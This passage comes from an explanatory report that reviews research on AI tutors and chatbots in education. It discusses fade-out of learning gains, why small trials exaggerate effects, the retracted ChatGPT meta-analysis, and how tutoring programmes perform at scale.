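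Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 earlier experiments that compared students who had used AI with students who had not, on tests taken without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Individual estimates ranged from the 0.19 SD loss with GPT Base to a gain of 0.86 SD among students who reviewed engineering material with a set sequence of prompts. An average over such different tools and tasks is a weak guide to any particular product, but it does show that harm is not the usual result, even though the most famous of these experiments, the Turkish trial, found it.

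### The few tests after a longer delay

Most of those 14 experiments tested students when the teaching ended. One exception was a ten-session programming trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, which also tested its 69 learners, aged 10 to 17, a week later. Those who practised with an AI that wrote code did 1.67 SD better during training, but no better on a test without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were 0.41 SD ahead at modifying code, though this was only marginally significant. Because there was no gain at first, the later one is hard to explain as retention, and chance or the different kind of test seems more likely.

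Walker and colleagues describe other tests given after about a week, with mixed results. Heldreth and colleagues found that 58 American high-school students remembered more neuroscience three to seven days after using an interactive AI version of a textbook than after using an ordinary digital one. Gardella and colleagues had 22 university programmers work with either GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or a human partner. When the programmers repeated the tasks alone about a week later, performance had dropped more among those who had worked with Copilot. Both samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

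A far larger experiment, by Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026), found no overall benefit among 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 American schools. It was separate from the two-year Khanmigo trial in Tennessee and much shorter. All the students practised mathematics on a learning platform, and some also had an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. The researchers separately varied whether students had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. The AI tutor slowed practice, so students got through fewer questions, and it did not improve their overall results on a test a week later. Where students had to get three in a row, it did raise scores on one of the items they had practised. The rule may have given them a reason to understand the hints, since they would need the method again on the next question. But the improvement did not extend to the broader measure of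 learning, and it may have been due to chance, which is more likely when researchers check several outcomes.

The longest delay between studying and testing was 45 days, in an experiment by Barcaui (2025) with 85 business students in Brazil. They prepared a presentation about AI, either with ChatGPT and no guidance on how to use it or with traditional resources. The ChatGPT group scored lower on a surprise test. The simplest explanation is that they spent less time preparing, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. That is still a real effect of having ChatGPT, because saving time is one of the main reasons to use it. The Middlebury experiment doesn't measure this effect, since both groups spent nearly all of their 35 minutes on the task. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge that AI could help students learn more per hour but less overall if they study for fewer hours.

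Akgun and Toker followed students for seven weeks, but their experiment addresses a different question, which is how the way students practise with an AI affects their test scores. All 89 students, undergraduates in an applied statistics course, began by attempting problems with an AI that probed their reasoning and withheld solutions, and then received the same instruction. For the next seven weeks, they practised with the AI in one of three randomly assigned ways. One group answered questions that adapted to their earlier mistakes, another answered a fixed set of questions, and a third asked the AI whatever they liked. On the final test, the groups averaged 78, 75 and 67 out of 100, respectively. The gap between adaptive questions and free use was 0.92 SD.

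Every group used AI throughout, so the trial did not compare AI with no AI. The students also practiced during the seven weeks, because the practice was the treatment. The trial does support the older finding that people remember more when they have to recall things, and it suggests that students left to direct an AI themselves often won't practice recall. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain, because scores on the first test did not predict scores on the last one at all, although the two were parallel versions of the same test. This suggests that the test measured students' knowledge rather poorly.

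### Ten years of mathematics problems

All of these experiments involve small amounts of AI use. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how several years of ordinary chatbot use have affected students' knowledge. They used records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. The study was not randomized, so its argument depends on a series of comparisons.

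A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. A graph problem in ALEKS requires the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to hand over to a chatbot. If students were using chatbots to skip work, they should have sped up on word problems but not on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Over the following eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 percent among high school students and 9 percent among middle school students. There was no detectable change among fifth graders, who have less freedom to use AI tools.

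It is unlikely that students simply became quicker at word problems. The researchers checked this using the same platform's placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a student can enter. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. Response times for word problems fell by about 12 percent relative to graph problems on unsupervised tests, but did not change on supervised ones.

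Students usually take the placement test before and after practising on the platform. One question in thirty is chosen at random instead of being matched to the student's level. To assess what students knew, Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 6,698 answers to these random questions from supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so if 60 percent of answers had been correct before, a 25 percent fall in the odds would bring that down to about 53 percent. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 percent, presumably because students were using AI during the test.

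There is strong evidence that students use chatbots to get through word problems, but weaker evidence that they know less as a result. The confidence interval for the fall in odds runs from 2 to 44 percent, so the true change could be tiny. The study-time records and the placement tests also come from different groups of students, and nobody observed which students used AI. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

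The pandemic could also have made word problems harder for students in these years. The placement records begin in the second half of 2020, so they contain no pre-pandemic baseline. If disrupted schooling left later cohorts weaker readers, they would do worse on supervised word problems even if they had never used a chatbot. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that the opposite result on unsupervised tests rules out such explanations, because weaker readers should do worse there too. But weaker reading and cheating together could produce the same pattern, because AI use during unsupervised tests would hide the decline. Colleges may also have changed which students they supervise once ChatGPT made cheating easy. It remains plausible that scores fell because students who used AI learned less, and the Turkish trial makes this more plausible, but these data can't establish it.

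### From a week to a year

A test after a week can rule out that students were only repeating what they had read minutes earlier. It is much weaker evidence about the following year, because a single follow-up cannot show whether the decline continues or levels off. Suppose the 7.2-point gain at Middlebury really did fall to 3.9 points in a week. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, about 0.6 points would be left after four weeks and almost nothing after three months. If students lost the fragile part of the gain in the first week and kept the rest, they would still be 3.9 points ahead a year later. Forgetting usually slows with time, so the actual decline probably lies between these two, but the one-week result is consistent with both. A second test after a few months would distinguish them.

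Over a school year, later lessons would also give the comparison group a chance to catch up, which is one cause of fade-out. Hardly any of the Middlebury students looked at their topic again during the week, so the second test measured mostly memory. Students in school will also keep using AI, well or badly, for the rest of the year. We therefore can't infer the effect of a year of regular use from what students retain after one 35-minute session.

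Early harm may also fade or grow. The students who practised with GPT Base were behind at the end of a 90-minute session. Their teachers may have closed the gap within a few lessons, or it might have grown if the students had kept copying answers all year.

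## Why do small early trials report larger effects than later ones?

An effect can shrink between one trial and the next even if students forget nothing, because the first estimate was too high. Most of the AI experiments described so far tested between a few dozen and a few hundred students, and education trials of that size report much larger effects than trials with thousands. The 747 randomized trials behind Kraft's thresholds show how steep the decline is:

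| Students in the trial | Median effect |
|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | 0.24 SD |
| 101 to 250 | 0.12 SD |
| 251 to 500 | 0.15 SD |
| 501 to 2,000 | 0.09 SD |
| More than 2,000 | 0.03 SD |

The pattern also holds in low- and middle-income countries. *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (Evans and Yuan, 2022) found that effects there were larger and more variable in small studies.

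A small sample by itself makes a randomized trial's estimate noisier, but the estimate is still as likely to be too low as too high. Small trials can therefore report larger effects on average only if low estimates go unreported or if small trials differ from large ones in some way other than size. There is good evidence that both happen.

### Selection for significance

Suppose an AI tutor raises scores by 0.10 SD, and a researcher randomly assigns 80 students to use it and 80 not to. The standard error, which describes how far an estimate typically lands from the truth, is √(1/80 + 1/80), or about 0.16 SD. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so an estimated gain in this trial must reach about 0.31 SD. That is about three times the true effect, so any significant gain would be an overestimate.

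If 1,000 teams ran this trial, about 92 would find a statistically significant gain, and their estimates would average 0.38 SD. Another five would find statistically significant harm. The other 903 teams' estimates would average about 0.07 SD, much closer to the true effect, but many of those teams might never publish. A reader who saw only the 92 significant gains would think the tutor almost four times as effective as it is.

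The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this exaggeration a Type M error, where M stands for magnitude. Their "exaggeration ratio" is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. Here the true effect is 0.10 SD, the standard error is 0.158, and the significance threshold is 0.31. The threshold is therefore z = (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.158 = 1.33 standard errors above the true effect. The average significant gain equals the true effect plus the standard error multiplied by φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and 1 − Φ(z) is the area under the curve beyond it. That fraction is 1.79, so the average is 0.10 + 0.158 × 1.79 = 0.38 SD, about 3.8 times the true effect.

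The exaggeration almost disappears in a trial with 5,000 students, provided that the researcher randomizes them individually:

| Trial of a tutor with a true effect of 0.10 SD | Standard error | Smallest significant gain | Chance of finding one | Average significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 students | 0.158 SD | 0.31 SD | 9% | 0.38 SD |
| 5,000 students | 0.028 SD | 0.055 SD | 94% | 0.10 SD |
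| 5,000 students, randomized as 200 classes | 0.061 SD | 0.12 SD | 38% | 0.16 SD |

The last row assumes that 15 percent of the variation in scores lies between classes. Students in the same class share a teacher and resemble each other, so 25 classmates provide much less information than 25 students from different classes. Even with 5,000 students, a statistically significant gain in such a trial would overstate the true effect by about 60 percent.

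How much to discount a small trial also depends on the likely size of the true effect. If the tutor really raised scores by 0.40 SD, 72 percent of trials with 160 students would find a significant gain, and the gains reported in those trials would be only about a fifth too large on average. Readers should therefore discount small trials heavily if they expect effects like those of most education programmes, but can discount them less if they already have good reason to expect large effects from AI tutors.

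Selection also happens outside journals, and it can make the reported effects too large even when no one is dishonest. Researchers may not write up a disappointing trial, or may measure several outcomes and emphasise the one that came out well. Journalists, companies and policymakers then choose which published results to repeat. Their choices may be one reason the five best-known AI trials look better than the wider record in the Stanford reviews.

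### Tests, developers and comparison groups

Small trials also tend to differ from large ones in how researchers run them. *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) examined 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes. Effects were roughly twice as large in small studies as in large ones, on the researchers' own tests as on independent tests, and in published articles as in unpublished documents. These factors overlap, since small studies more often use the researchers' own tests, so we can't multiply these ratios and conclude that a small published study with its own test exaggerates effects eightfold.

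Part of the difference in effect sizes between tests is arithmetic. Suppose an exam has 40 questions, eight of them on fractions, and a tutor raises the average number of correct answers on the fractions questions from 4.0 to 5.2 and changes nothing else. If the SD is 2 on the fractions questions and 8 on the whole exam, the same gain is an effect of 1.2 / 2 = 0.60 SD on fractions and 1.2 / 8 = 0.15 SD on the exam. The fractions score is a fair measure of whether the tutor teaches fractions, but it is a poor guide to the exam results a school can expect.

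A researcher's test is unfair when it contains material or question formats that only the treated students have practised. Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin used the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of education studies, to compare effects on tests made by researchers or programme developers with effects on independent tests. Their sample had 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes, according to EdCentral. Effects were larger on the researchers' and developers' tests. Differences in study quality, students or how faithfully schools delivered the programme did not appear to explain the gap. Wolf and Harbatkin concluded that the two kinds of test measure largely different things, and they question whether policymakers responsible for results on independent tests should rely on results from the other kind.

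Much of the AI research relies on the first kind. The commentary *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* reports that, among the studies in two meta-analyses of chatbots and ChatGPT, only 12 percent used standardized achievement tests and 10 percent used real-life outcomes such as course grades.

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) found larger effects in the same government collection when developers had carried out or commissioned the evaluation. Besides choosing the test, a developer can choose favourable schools, train the teachers personally and leave a disappointing result unpublished.

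The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a British charity, pays independent evaluators for all its trials. Comparing two types of these trials gives a rough idea of how much the developer's presence affects the results. "Efficacy" trials test a programme under ideal conditions, while "effectiveness" trials are usually larger and involve less oversight by the developer. In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019) report average effects of 0.05 SD for the efficacy trials and 0.01 SD for the effectiveness trials. The programmes differed between the two groups, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with developers.

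A weak comparison condition also inflates effects. LearnLM, for example, looked almost twice as effective against prewritten hints as against human tutors.

The effect of using volunteers is harder to measure. Schools and teachers are more likely to join a trial if they expect to benefit, and unwilling schools seldom let researchers in to make the comparison. Researchers can measure one part of this effect, though. A narrow group of students has a smaller standard deviation in scores, so the same gain produces a larger standardized effect. This made the Chicago tutoring effect look about a fifth larger.

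Testing early can affect a trial's result as much as the choice of test. If the declines seen with Guru and at Middlebury are typical, a trial that tests students at the end of the lesson will report nearly twice the effect of an identical trial that waits a week or two.

Cheung and Slavin's comparison of published and unpublished studies suggests that missing null results account for much of the inflation in reported effects, but this evidence is indirect. The unpublished studies include reports by contract evaluators, who often run larger trials with independent tests, so they might have found smaller effects whether or not they were published. A set of trials in which researchers had to publish every result would provide a better check.

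### What large trials find on average

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis assembled such a set from the EEF and its American counterpart, the National Center for Education Evaluation. Both funders require researchers to specify their outcomes and analysis in advance and publish the findings regardless of the result. The 141 trials involved 1.2 million schoolchildren and tested programmes meant to raise achievement, all of which the funders had considered promising.

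The average effect was 0.06 SD (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.08), or 0.04 SD when more precise trials were given more weight. Individual estimates ranged from a loss of 0.16 SD to a gain of 0.74 SD, and 23 percent of the trials found a significant gain. By contrast, John Hattie's synthesis of more than 800 education meta-analyses found an average effect of 0.40 SD. Kraft's collection shows a similar drop, from a median of 0.10 SD overall to 0.03 SD in 49 trials funded by the US Department of Education, which also requires researchers to commit to their plans in advance and report their results.

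Lortie-Forgues and Inglis consider three explanations for such small effects. The research that inspired the programmes may have been unreliable. Developers may have turned sound research into weak programmes, or schools may have delivered them poorly. Or the programmes may have worked, but the trials used outcomes too remote to show the benefit. In one EEF trial, for example, schools offered pupils money to motivate them, but the evaluators measured national exam results instead of motivation. If remote outcomes are the main reason, the larger early estimates may have been accurate for the narrow skills tested.

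Most of these trials were still too small to measure effects of this size. A trial of average precision could find a significant gain only if its estimate reached about 0.15 SD, two and a half times the average effect, so citing only the successful trials would exaggerate the effect here too, despite the large samples. Detecting an effect of 0.04 SD reliably would take nearly 20,000 students, even with individual randomization. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis classed 40 percent of the trials as uninformative, meaning that the results did not favour either a useful effect or the absence of one. In *Experimental education research*, Sims, Anders and colleagues argue that wide margins of error and small effects that vary from place to place have limited the practical value of education trials.

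The large trials' average of 0.06 SD doesn't predict the effect of AI tutors, because the programmes tested included chess lessons, free breakfasts and text messages to parents. Human tutoring, which is more similar to AI tutoring, has averaged 0.29 SD in published and unpublished trials of many sizes. But the large trials do show how promising education programmes usually perform when independent researchers test them on a broad outcome and can't withhold the result, so an early estimate several times larger than 0.06 SD needs an explanation.

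### The meta-analyses of ChatGPT

Some reviews of ChatGPT report averages more than ten times larger. In 2025, Deng and colleagues combined 62 studies and found an effect of 0.70 SD. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan combined 51 and found 0.87 SD for learning performance. *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* puts the effect of generative AI on achievement at 1.19 SD across 52 studies. Pooling many studies reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. Also, 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 articles were in Deng and colleagues' review, so those two results are only partly independent.

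Wang and Fan's paper appeared in May 2025 in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. Government Technology reported that the paper suggested governments could promote ChatGPT in universities and secondary schools. Other researchers cited it more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

Six days after publication, Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues posted a reanalysis of the same data, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. Once they adjusted for missing null results, the effects shrank greatly and the evidence of a benefit disappeared. Another critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, listed many errors Wang and Fan had made in copying data from the original studies and urged the editors to consider a retraction.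 The journal retracted the paper on April 22, 2026, almost a year after it appeared. The notice cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" without listing them.

The retraction removes Wang and Fan's average but doesn't settle whether the underlying studies are sound, and other reviews also use most of them. In *ChatGPT in Education*, Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025) proposed three minimum conditions for interpreting such a study. Researchers should describe exactly what the ChatGPT group did, describe what the comparison group did, and use a valid measure of learning. Weidlich and colleagues checked some of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review, and only a small minority met all three conditions.

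In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) then audited the studies in both reviews. They checked whether the two groups in each study had the same teaching methods, time to learn and practice with the kind of test used.

| | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons audited | 63 | 46 |
| Teaching methods clearly matched | 11 | 4 |
| Learning tested directly, without ChatGPT | 41 | 28 |
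| Of these, ChatGPT group significantly better | 27 | 18 |
| Of these, groups clearly matched on methods, practice and time | 1 | 2 |

In seven of the comparisons from the first review and eight from the second, students in the ChatGPT group could use it during the final test. Those scores measure assisted performance, so including them in an average effect on learning is a mistake. The 51 articles Wang and Fan reviewed also included a duplicate, an already retracted paper, a study that didn't compare groups, and another meta-analysis.

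The figures for matched groups need caution because, in over half of the comparisons, the original paper did not give enough detail to tell whether the teaching methods matched. If Lawson and colleagues counted every unclear case as a pass, 68 percent of the comparisons in the first review and 63 percent in the second passed all three checks. Unmatched methods also matter less to a school than to a researcher trying to isolate the effect of ChatGPT. If ChatGPT gives students feedback they would not otherwise have received, the school benefits, although a cheaper source of feedback might have worked as well. In the first review, the methods favoured the ChatGPT group in 18 of the 19 cases where they clearly differed.

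Statisticians have two main ways to allow for missing studies. They can check whether reported effects rise as studies become less precise, and extrapolate to the effect a perfectly precise study would find. They can also estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, and give extra weight to the few non-significant results that were. Bartoš and colleagues later extended their analysis to 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses of AI and learning. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, they averaged over several models of publication bias and estimated an effect of 0.20 SD, about a third of the unadjusted figure, with an interval from zero to 0.32 SD.

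An average of 0.20 SD would still be large on a standardized test, but few of these studies used one. The average also combines very different tools and uses. The analysis implies that the effect in a new study could plausibly range from a loss of 1.5 SD to a gain of 1.9 SD, so the average barely helps predict how a particular AI tutor will perform.

Other reviews found no sign of missing studies. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics that is updated every two months. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants and estimates an effect of 0.52 SD, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.72. The studies average about 164 participants, almost exactly the size of the small trial in the worked example. If the true effect were 0.10 SD and researchers published only significant gains, the average published effect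 would be about 0.38 SD, so selection for significance alone probably can't explain 0.52.

So some of that figure may be real, and some may come from the other sources of inflation. Effects were larger when the AI supplemented a teacher's instruction than when it replaced it, which could mean that AI and teachers work well together or that the students got extra help. Strohmaier and colleagues include non-randomized studies and cite another review's warning that standardized outcomes remain scarce in this field. With only 37 studies, a check for publication bias could also miss a moderate amount.

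In programming, the estimates are much lower. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) reports effects on learning between 0.06 and 0.21 SD, depending on which single study the researchers leave out, and again finds no sign of missing studies. These estimates are close to the bias-adjusted average across all subjects and to the 0.19 SD that Contractor and Reyes found for tests without AI. The reviews cover different tools and students, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, an average near 0.2 SD on the researchers' own early tests is much more believable than 0.87 SD.

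The problems go beyond a single retracted paper. Strohmaier and colleagues report that Patrick O'Neill examined 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education and found serious faults in all of them. Reviews of other school programmes have similar weaknesses. Pellegrini, Pigott and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Methodological Quality of Education Intervention Meta-Analyses*, checked 247 meta-analyses and found that researchers rarely registered their plans in advance, shared their data or used the best available statistical methods.

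Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh expects technology companies to fill the gap with their own trials. Williamson's article for the National Education Policy Center, *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, cites Google's school trials in Sierra Leone and Britain. Such trials are often better designed than the studies in these reviews, but they would make developer effects a larger part of the problem.

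### Do small trials simply deliver better teaching?

The larger effects in small trials may often be genuine. A team can train every teacher, visit lessons and notice when students stop using the software in four schools but not in 400, so the programme itself may get worse as it expands. If so, the small trial correctly measured the effect of a well-delivered programme, and the later trial measured the effect of a weaker one. Tutoring effects do decline as programmes grow, which is consistent with this explanation but also with selection for significance.

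Better delivery can't explain all of the inflation in early results. It is unrelated to any inflation caused by students using ChatGPT during a final test. It is also a poor explanation for why effects are larger on researchers' own tests than on independent ones, because the gap remained after Wolf and Harbatkin accounted for delivery. In 50 of the studies they analysed, researchers used both kinds of test in the same area of learning, so the programme and its delivery were the same for both.

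The 141 large trials partly test whether programs really work much better in small trials, because researchers had to publish every result. The smaller trials in that set produced more extreme results in both directions, as chance would predict. Giving every trial equal weight, instead of giving the precise ones more, raises the average effect only from 0.04 to 0.06 SD. That increase is consistent with a modest benefit from close attention, as is the difference between the EEF's efficacy and effectiveness trials. But half of the 141 trials had more than 2,300 students, so they can't rule out a larger benefit in trials with 100 or 200.

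A direct test would randomly assign schools to use the same AI tutor with either intensive support or the ordinary instructions, then give all the students the same independent exam. The difference in scores between the two groups would be the effect of better delivery, because neither selection nor the choice of test could explain it.

Researchers could also repeat small successful trials at the same size, with the same support and the same kind of test, and commit in advance to publishing the results. If the original 0.38 SD came from unusually good delivery, the repeats should also average about 0.38 SD. If it came from selection, they should average closer to the true effect of 0.10 SD. One repeat with 160 students would be too noisy to distinguish these two explanations reliably, but averaging four would reduce the standard error to about 0.08 SD, which is small enough.

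## What happened when tutoring and learning software were expanded?

Human tutoring is a good test of whether findings from trials hold when a programme expands, because trial results led many schools to adopt it. After the pandemic, the US government gave public schools $190 billion in relief money, and by one estimate states and districts spent more than $3 billion of it on tutoring. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 randomized trials of human tutoring to estimate the likely effect of such large programmes. The *Review of Educational Research* published the analysis in June 2026.

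### Larger programmes, smaller effects

In the 2024 version, the average effect across all the trials was 0.42 SD. This average comes mostly from small programmes, since 59 percent of the trials offered tutoring to fewer than 100 students. About half of the trials tested reading programmes in the first years of school. Results varied so much that a new programme could plausibly have any effect from a loss of 0.31 SD to a gain of 1.16 SD.

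The average falls steadily as programmes get larger:

| Students assigned to tutoring | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 SD |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 SD |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 SD |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 SD |

Kraft and colleagues then kept only American trials that used standardized tests, the results an American school district would care about most. The average effect was 0.21 SD for programmes with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more, between a third and a half of the full-sample figure. Most of the drop comes from programme size, since excluding the researchers' own tests lowered the overall average by only 0.07 SD and excluding foreign trials by 0.03 SD.

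The largest programmes matter most for national policy. In American districts that offer intensive tutoring, about 28 percent of students take part. If every district tutored that share, about three-quarters of public school students would live in districts with programmes of at least 1,000 students. But only nine of the 265 trials were that large, so the 0.16 SD estimate for programmes of this size is imprecise.

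Studies without random assignment suggest that randomized trials may overstate the gains from large tutoring programmes. In eight American districts that served more than 12,000 students in 2022–23, researchers estimated gains of 0.03 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading, neither clearly different from zero. Britain's National Tutoring Programme raised primary pupils' scores by 0.06 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in English but had no effect on older pupils. Auditors in the Australian state of Victoria found no significant effect from a similar scheme. Schools chose which students to tutor, so some of these estimates could be too low if the tutored students were already falling behind in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

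### Four explanations for the decline

The decline could be an artefact of how researchers measure and publish results. Kraft and colleagues looked for signs of missing studies and found mixed evidence. The estimates were not lopsided around their average and did not cluster just past the threshold for statistical significance. However, trials in peer-reviewed journals averaged 0.45 SD, while working papers and reports averaged 0.22 SD. The working papers and reports also tend to be newer, and newer trials generally find smaller effects, so the gap does not prove that journals rejected disappointing results. Small programmes may also select a narrower range of students, which makes the same gain look larger in SDs.

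Programmes also change as they grow. Those with more than 400 students were about 10 percentage points less likely to offer one-to-one tutoring than those with fewer than 100. Programmes with more than 1,000 students planned an average of 27 hours of tutoring, while those with 100 to 399 planned 39. When Kraft and colleagues adjusted for these and other recorded differences, such as the type of test and the decade of publication, the link between programme size and effect weakened by roughly 30 percent. The rest of the decline comes from differences the trials did not record, or from selective publication.

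Differences in the students served may explain why larger programmes had smaller effects. Small programmes had larger shares of English learners, students with special educational needs and students from low-income families. Several earlier studies found that tutoring helped struggling or disadvantaged students more, so a programme that expands to other students may have a smaller average effect even if it helps the original group as much as before.

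The last explanation is that schools deliver large programmes less well than small ones. This is hard to test because few trials measured the quality of delivery, and the figures for hours are what programmes planned, not what students received. But surveys and interviews support it. Most American principals reported problems with money, timetables or staffing, and districts often reached fewer students, for less time, than they had intended.

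Effects seem to shrink less with programme size in some programmes than in others. Researchers often recommend a package of features: tutoring in person, at school and during school hours, in groups of no more than three, at least three times a week, with a set curriculum and at least 15 hours in total. Across all trials, the average effect was 54 percent smaller in programmes with 400 to 999 students than in those with fewer than 100. Among programmes with the full package, it was 44 percent smaller. Kraft and colleagues found no decline up to 1,000 students among recent American programmes with the package when they left out extreme results. There is almost no evidence beyond that size, because only one of the largest programmes had every feature. Nobody randomly assigned programmes to adopt the package, so part of its apparent benefit may come from better-run organisations choosing it.

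### Nashville

Nashville's public schools tried to build a large tutoring programme themselves. In *The Scaling Dynamics and Causal Effects of a District-Operated Tutoring Program* (2024), Kraft, Edwards and Cannata followed its growth from a pilot with 132 students in three schools in spring 2021 to about 4,000 students in 101 schools in spring 2023.

The programme changed a great deal along the way:

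| | Spring 2021 | Spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring by volunteers | 100% | 5% |
| Tutoring by district staff | 0% | 85% |
| One-to-one tutoring | 100% | 11% |
| Tutoring in person | 0% | 93% |
| Tutoring during school hours | 100% | 49% |

The district ran short of volunteers once college students returned to campus, so it paid its own teachers to tutor. Teachers could tutor three students at a time, which helped contain the cost, but most were free only before or after school. Delivery improved in several respects as the programme grew. Students attended an average of 24 sessions a semester by the end, up from 16 in the first semester of expansion, and both tutors and school coordinators became more satisfied.

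The effects on learning were still modest. In the pilot, researchers randomly assigned 278 students to tutoring or no tutoring and found no clear effect, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. In the fall of 2021, the researchers randomly chose 29 schools to start tutoring and 39 to wait. Students who took part gained an estimated 0.04 SD in reading and 0.03 SD in mathematics, with wide margins of error. Kraft, Edwards and Cannata then compared how the scores of tutored and untutored students changed over four semesters, and estimated a gain of 0.09 SD in reading and none in mathematics.

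The reading gain rests on the weakest part of the evidence. The What Works Clearinghouse reviewed the study in 2026 and accepted both randomized parts, but with reservations because many students or schools had dropped out of the analysis. Neither part showed a significant effect on test scores. The clearinghouse rejected the four-semester comparison because the tutored and untutored students were too different at the start. Comparing changes in scores corrects for some of that difference, but only if the two groups would have progressed at the same rate without tutoring.

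The comparison condition may partly explain the disappointing result. Students who were tutored during the school day missed time on adaptive learning software or in small-group teaching, so the study measured the gain over another form of individual help. The tutoring was also fairly brief, with a target of 15 to 18 hours a semester. It followed the normal curriculum for each grade, which may have suited average students best. Reading gains reached 0.22 SD for students in the middle of the district's score range, but students at the top and bottom showed no gains.

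Nashville also shows how much the choice of SD matters. The SD of scores in the pilot's comparison group was only 0.46 times the district's SD. A gain of 0.09 district SDs would have been 0.09 / 0.46 = 0.20 SD if the researchers had used the pilot students' SD, as many small trials do.

### Good tutoring, but too little of it

The largest randomized test of intensive tutoring since the pandemic is the Personalized Learning Initiative, run by the University of Chicago Education Lab and the research organisation MDRC. In 2024 the Lab's *National Study Finds In-School High Dosage Tutoring Is Successfully Accelerating Student Learning* reported "large and positive effects" on mathematics in Chicago and in Fulton County, Georgia. *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) gave results for 2023–24 from eight sites, including large and small districts, a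 charter network and schools across New Mexico.

The researchers randomly assigned more than 16,000 students to tutoring or to normal school services. Some sites also tested a cheaper model, which usually had larger groups or alternated between a tutor and software.

| | Standard model | Cheaper model | Earlier Saga trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per student | about $2,000 | about $1,200 | – |
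| Students who attended at least once | 86% | 79% | – |
| Hours received by participants | 17 | 13 | 34 to 82 |
| Intention-to-treat effect | 0.046 SD | 0.065 SD | – |
| Effect on participants | 0.055 SD | 0.085 SD | 0.26 SD |

The last column describes tutoring by Saga Education, a nonprofit whose pre-pandemic trials served as the model for the programme. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that students at the new sites learned about as much per hour as Saga's students had, but received far fewer hours of tutoring. The figures are consistent with that conclusion. Saga's effect of 0.26 SD is equivalent to 0.003 to 0.008 SD per hour, compared with about 0.003 for the standard model at the new sites and 0.006 for the cheaper one.

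Doubling the hours would not necessarily double the gain. Students in the cheaper model received fewer hours and gained slightly more, although the difference could be chance. The researchers also drew the trend lines on their graphs through zero, so the lines would slope upwards whenever the average effect was positive, even if additional hours made no difference. Other evidence is mixed. In the meta-analysis by Kraft and colleagues, programmes with more than 60 hours had the smallest effects, possibly because they enrolled students with the greatest difficulties, but four trials that randomly varied the amount of tutoring tended to favour more of it. More hours would probably help, but nobody knows by how much.

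Tutoring hours fell short partly because schools planned fewer than Saga had provided and then missed even those targets. Many sites didn't start until spring, and school staff said that too many other demands competed for the school day. Monica Bhatt gives a similar explanation in Chalkbeat's *the rise and fall of high dosage tutoring*, saying that the earlier research had studied deluxe programmes. *The Dosage Dilemma* (2026) examined three ways of providing tutoring in school and reports that participation rarely reaches the desired level. According to Education Week (2025), the research supports providing about 50 hours in a semester, which schools often find hard to do.

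Comparison students also had more help than in the past. Over 80 percent of the school coordinators said most of their students could use learning software, and federal relief money was paying for other support. Tutoring might therefore have a larger effect in schools that offer less of this help.

### Software in ordinary classrooms

Software avoids the shortage of tutors, but teachers still have to fit it into their lessons and learn to use it. Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, developed years before large language models, combined classroom lessons with a program that followed students' work step by step and gave hints. A RAND Corporation team led by John Pane tested it in 147 schools across seven states, under conditions close to those a school would have if it bought the program normally. Schools that adopted it saw no gain in the first year. In the second year, with a new group of students,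 high schools gained about 0.20 SD. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant.

If the trial had lasted only one year, researchers would have concluded that Cognitive Tutor did not work. Teachers may have needed a year to learn how to combine the software with their lessons, though the trial did not test this directly. But a second year does not always help. In the 2000s the US Department of Education sponsored randomized trials of 16 reading and mathematics products in 132 schools, which found no significant gains in the first year. Second-year results covered ten of the products, only one of which significantly raised scores.

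### The 5 percent problem

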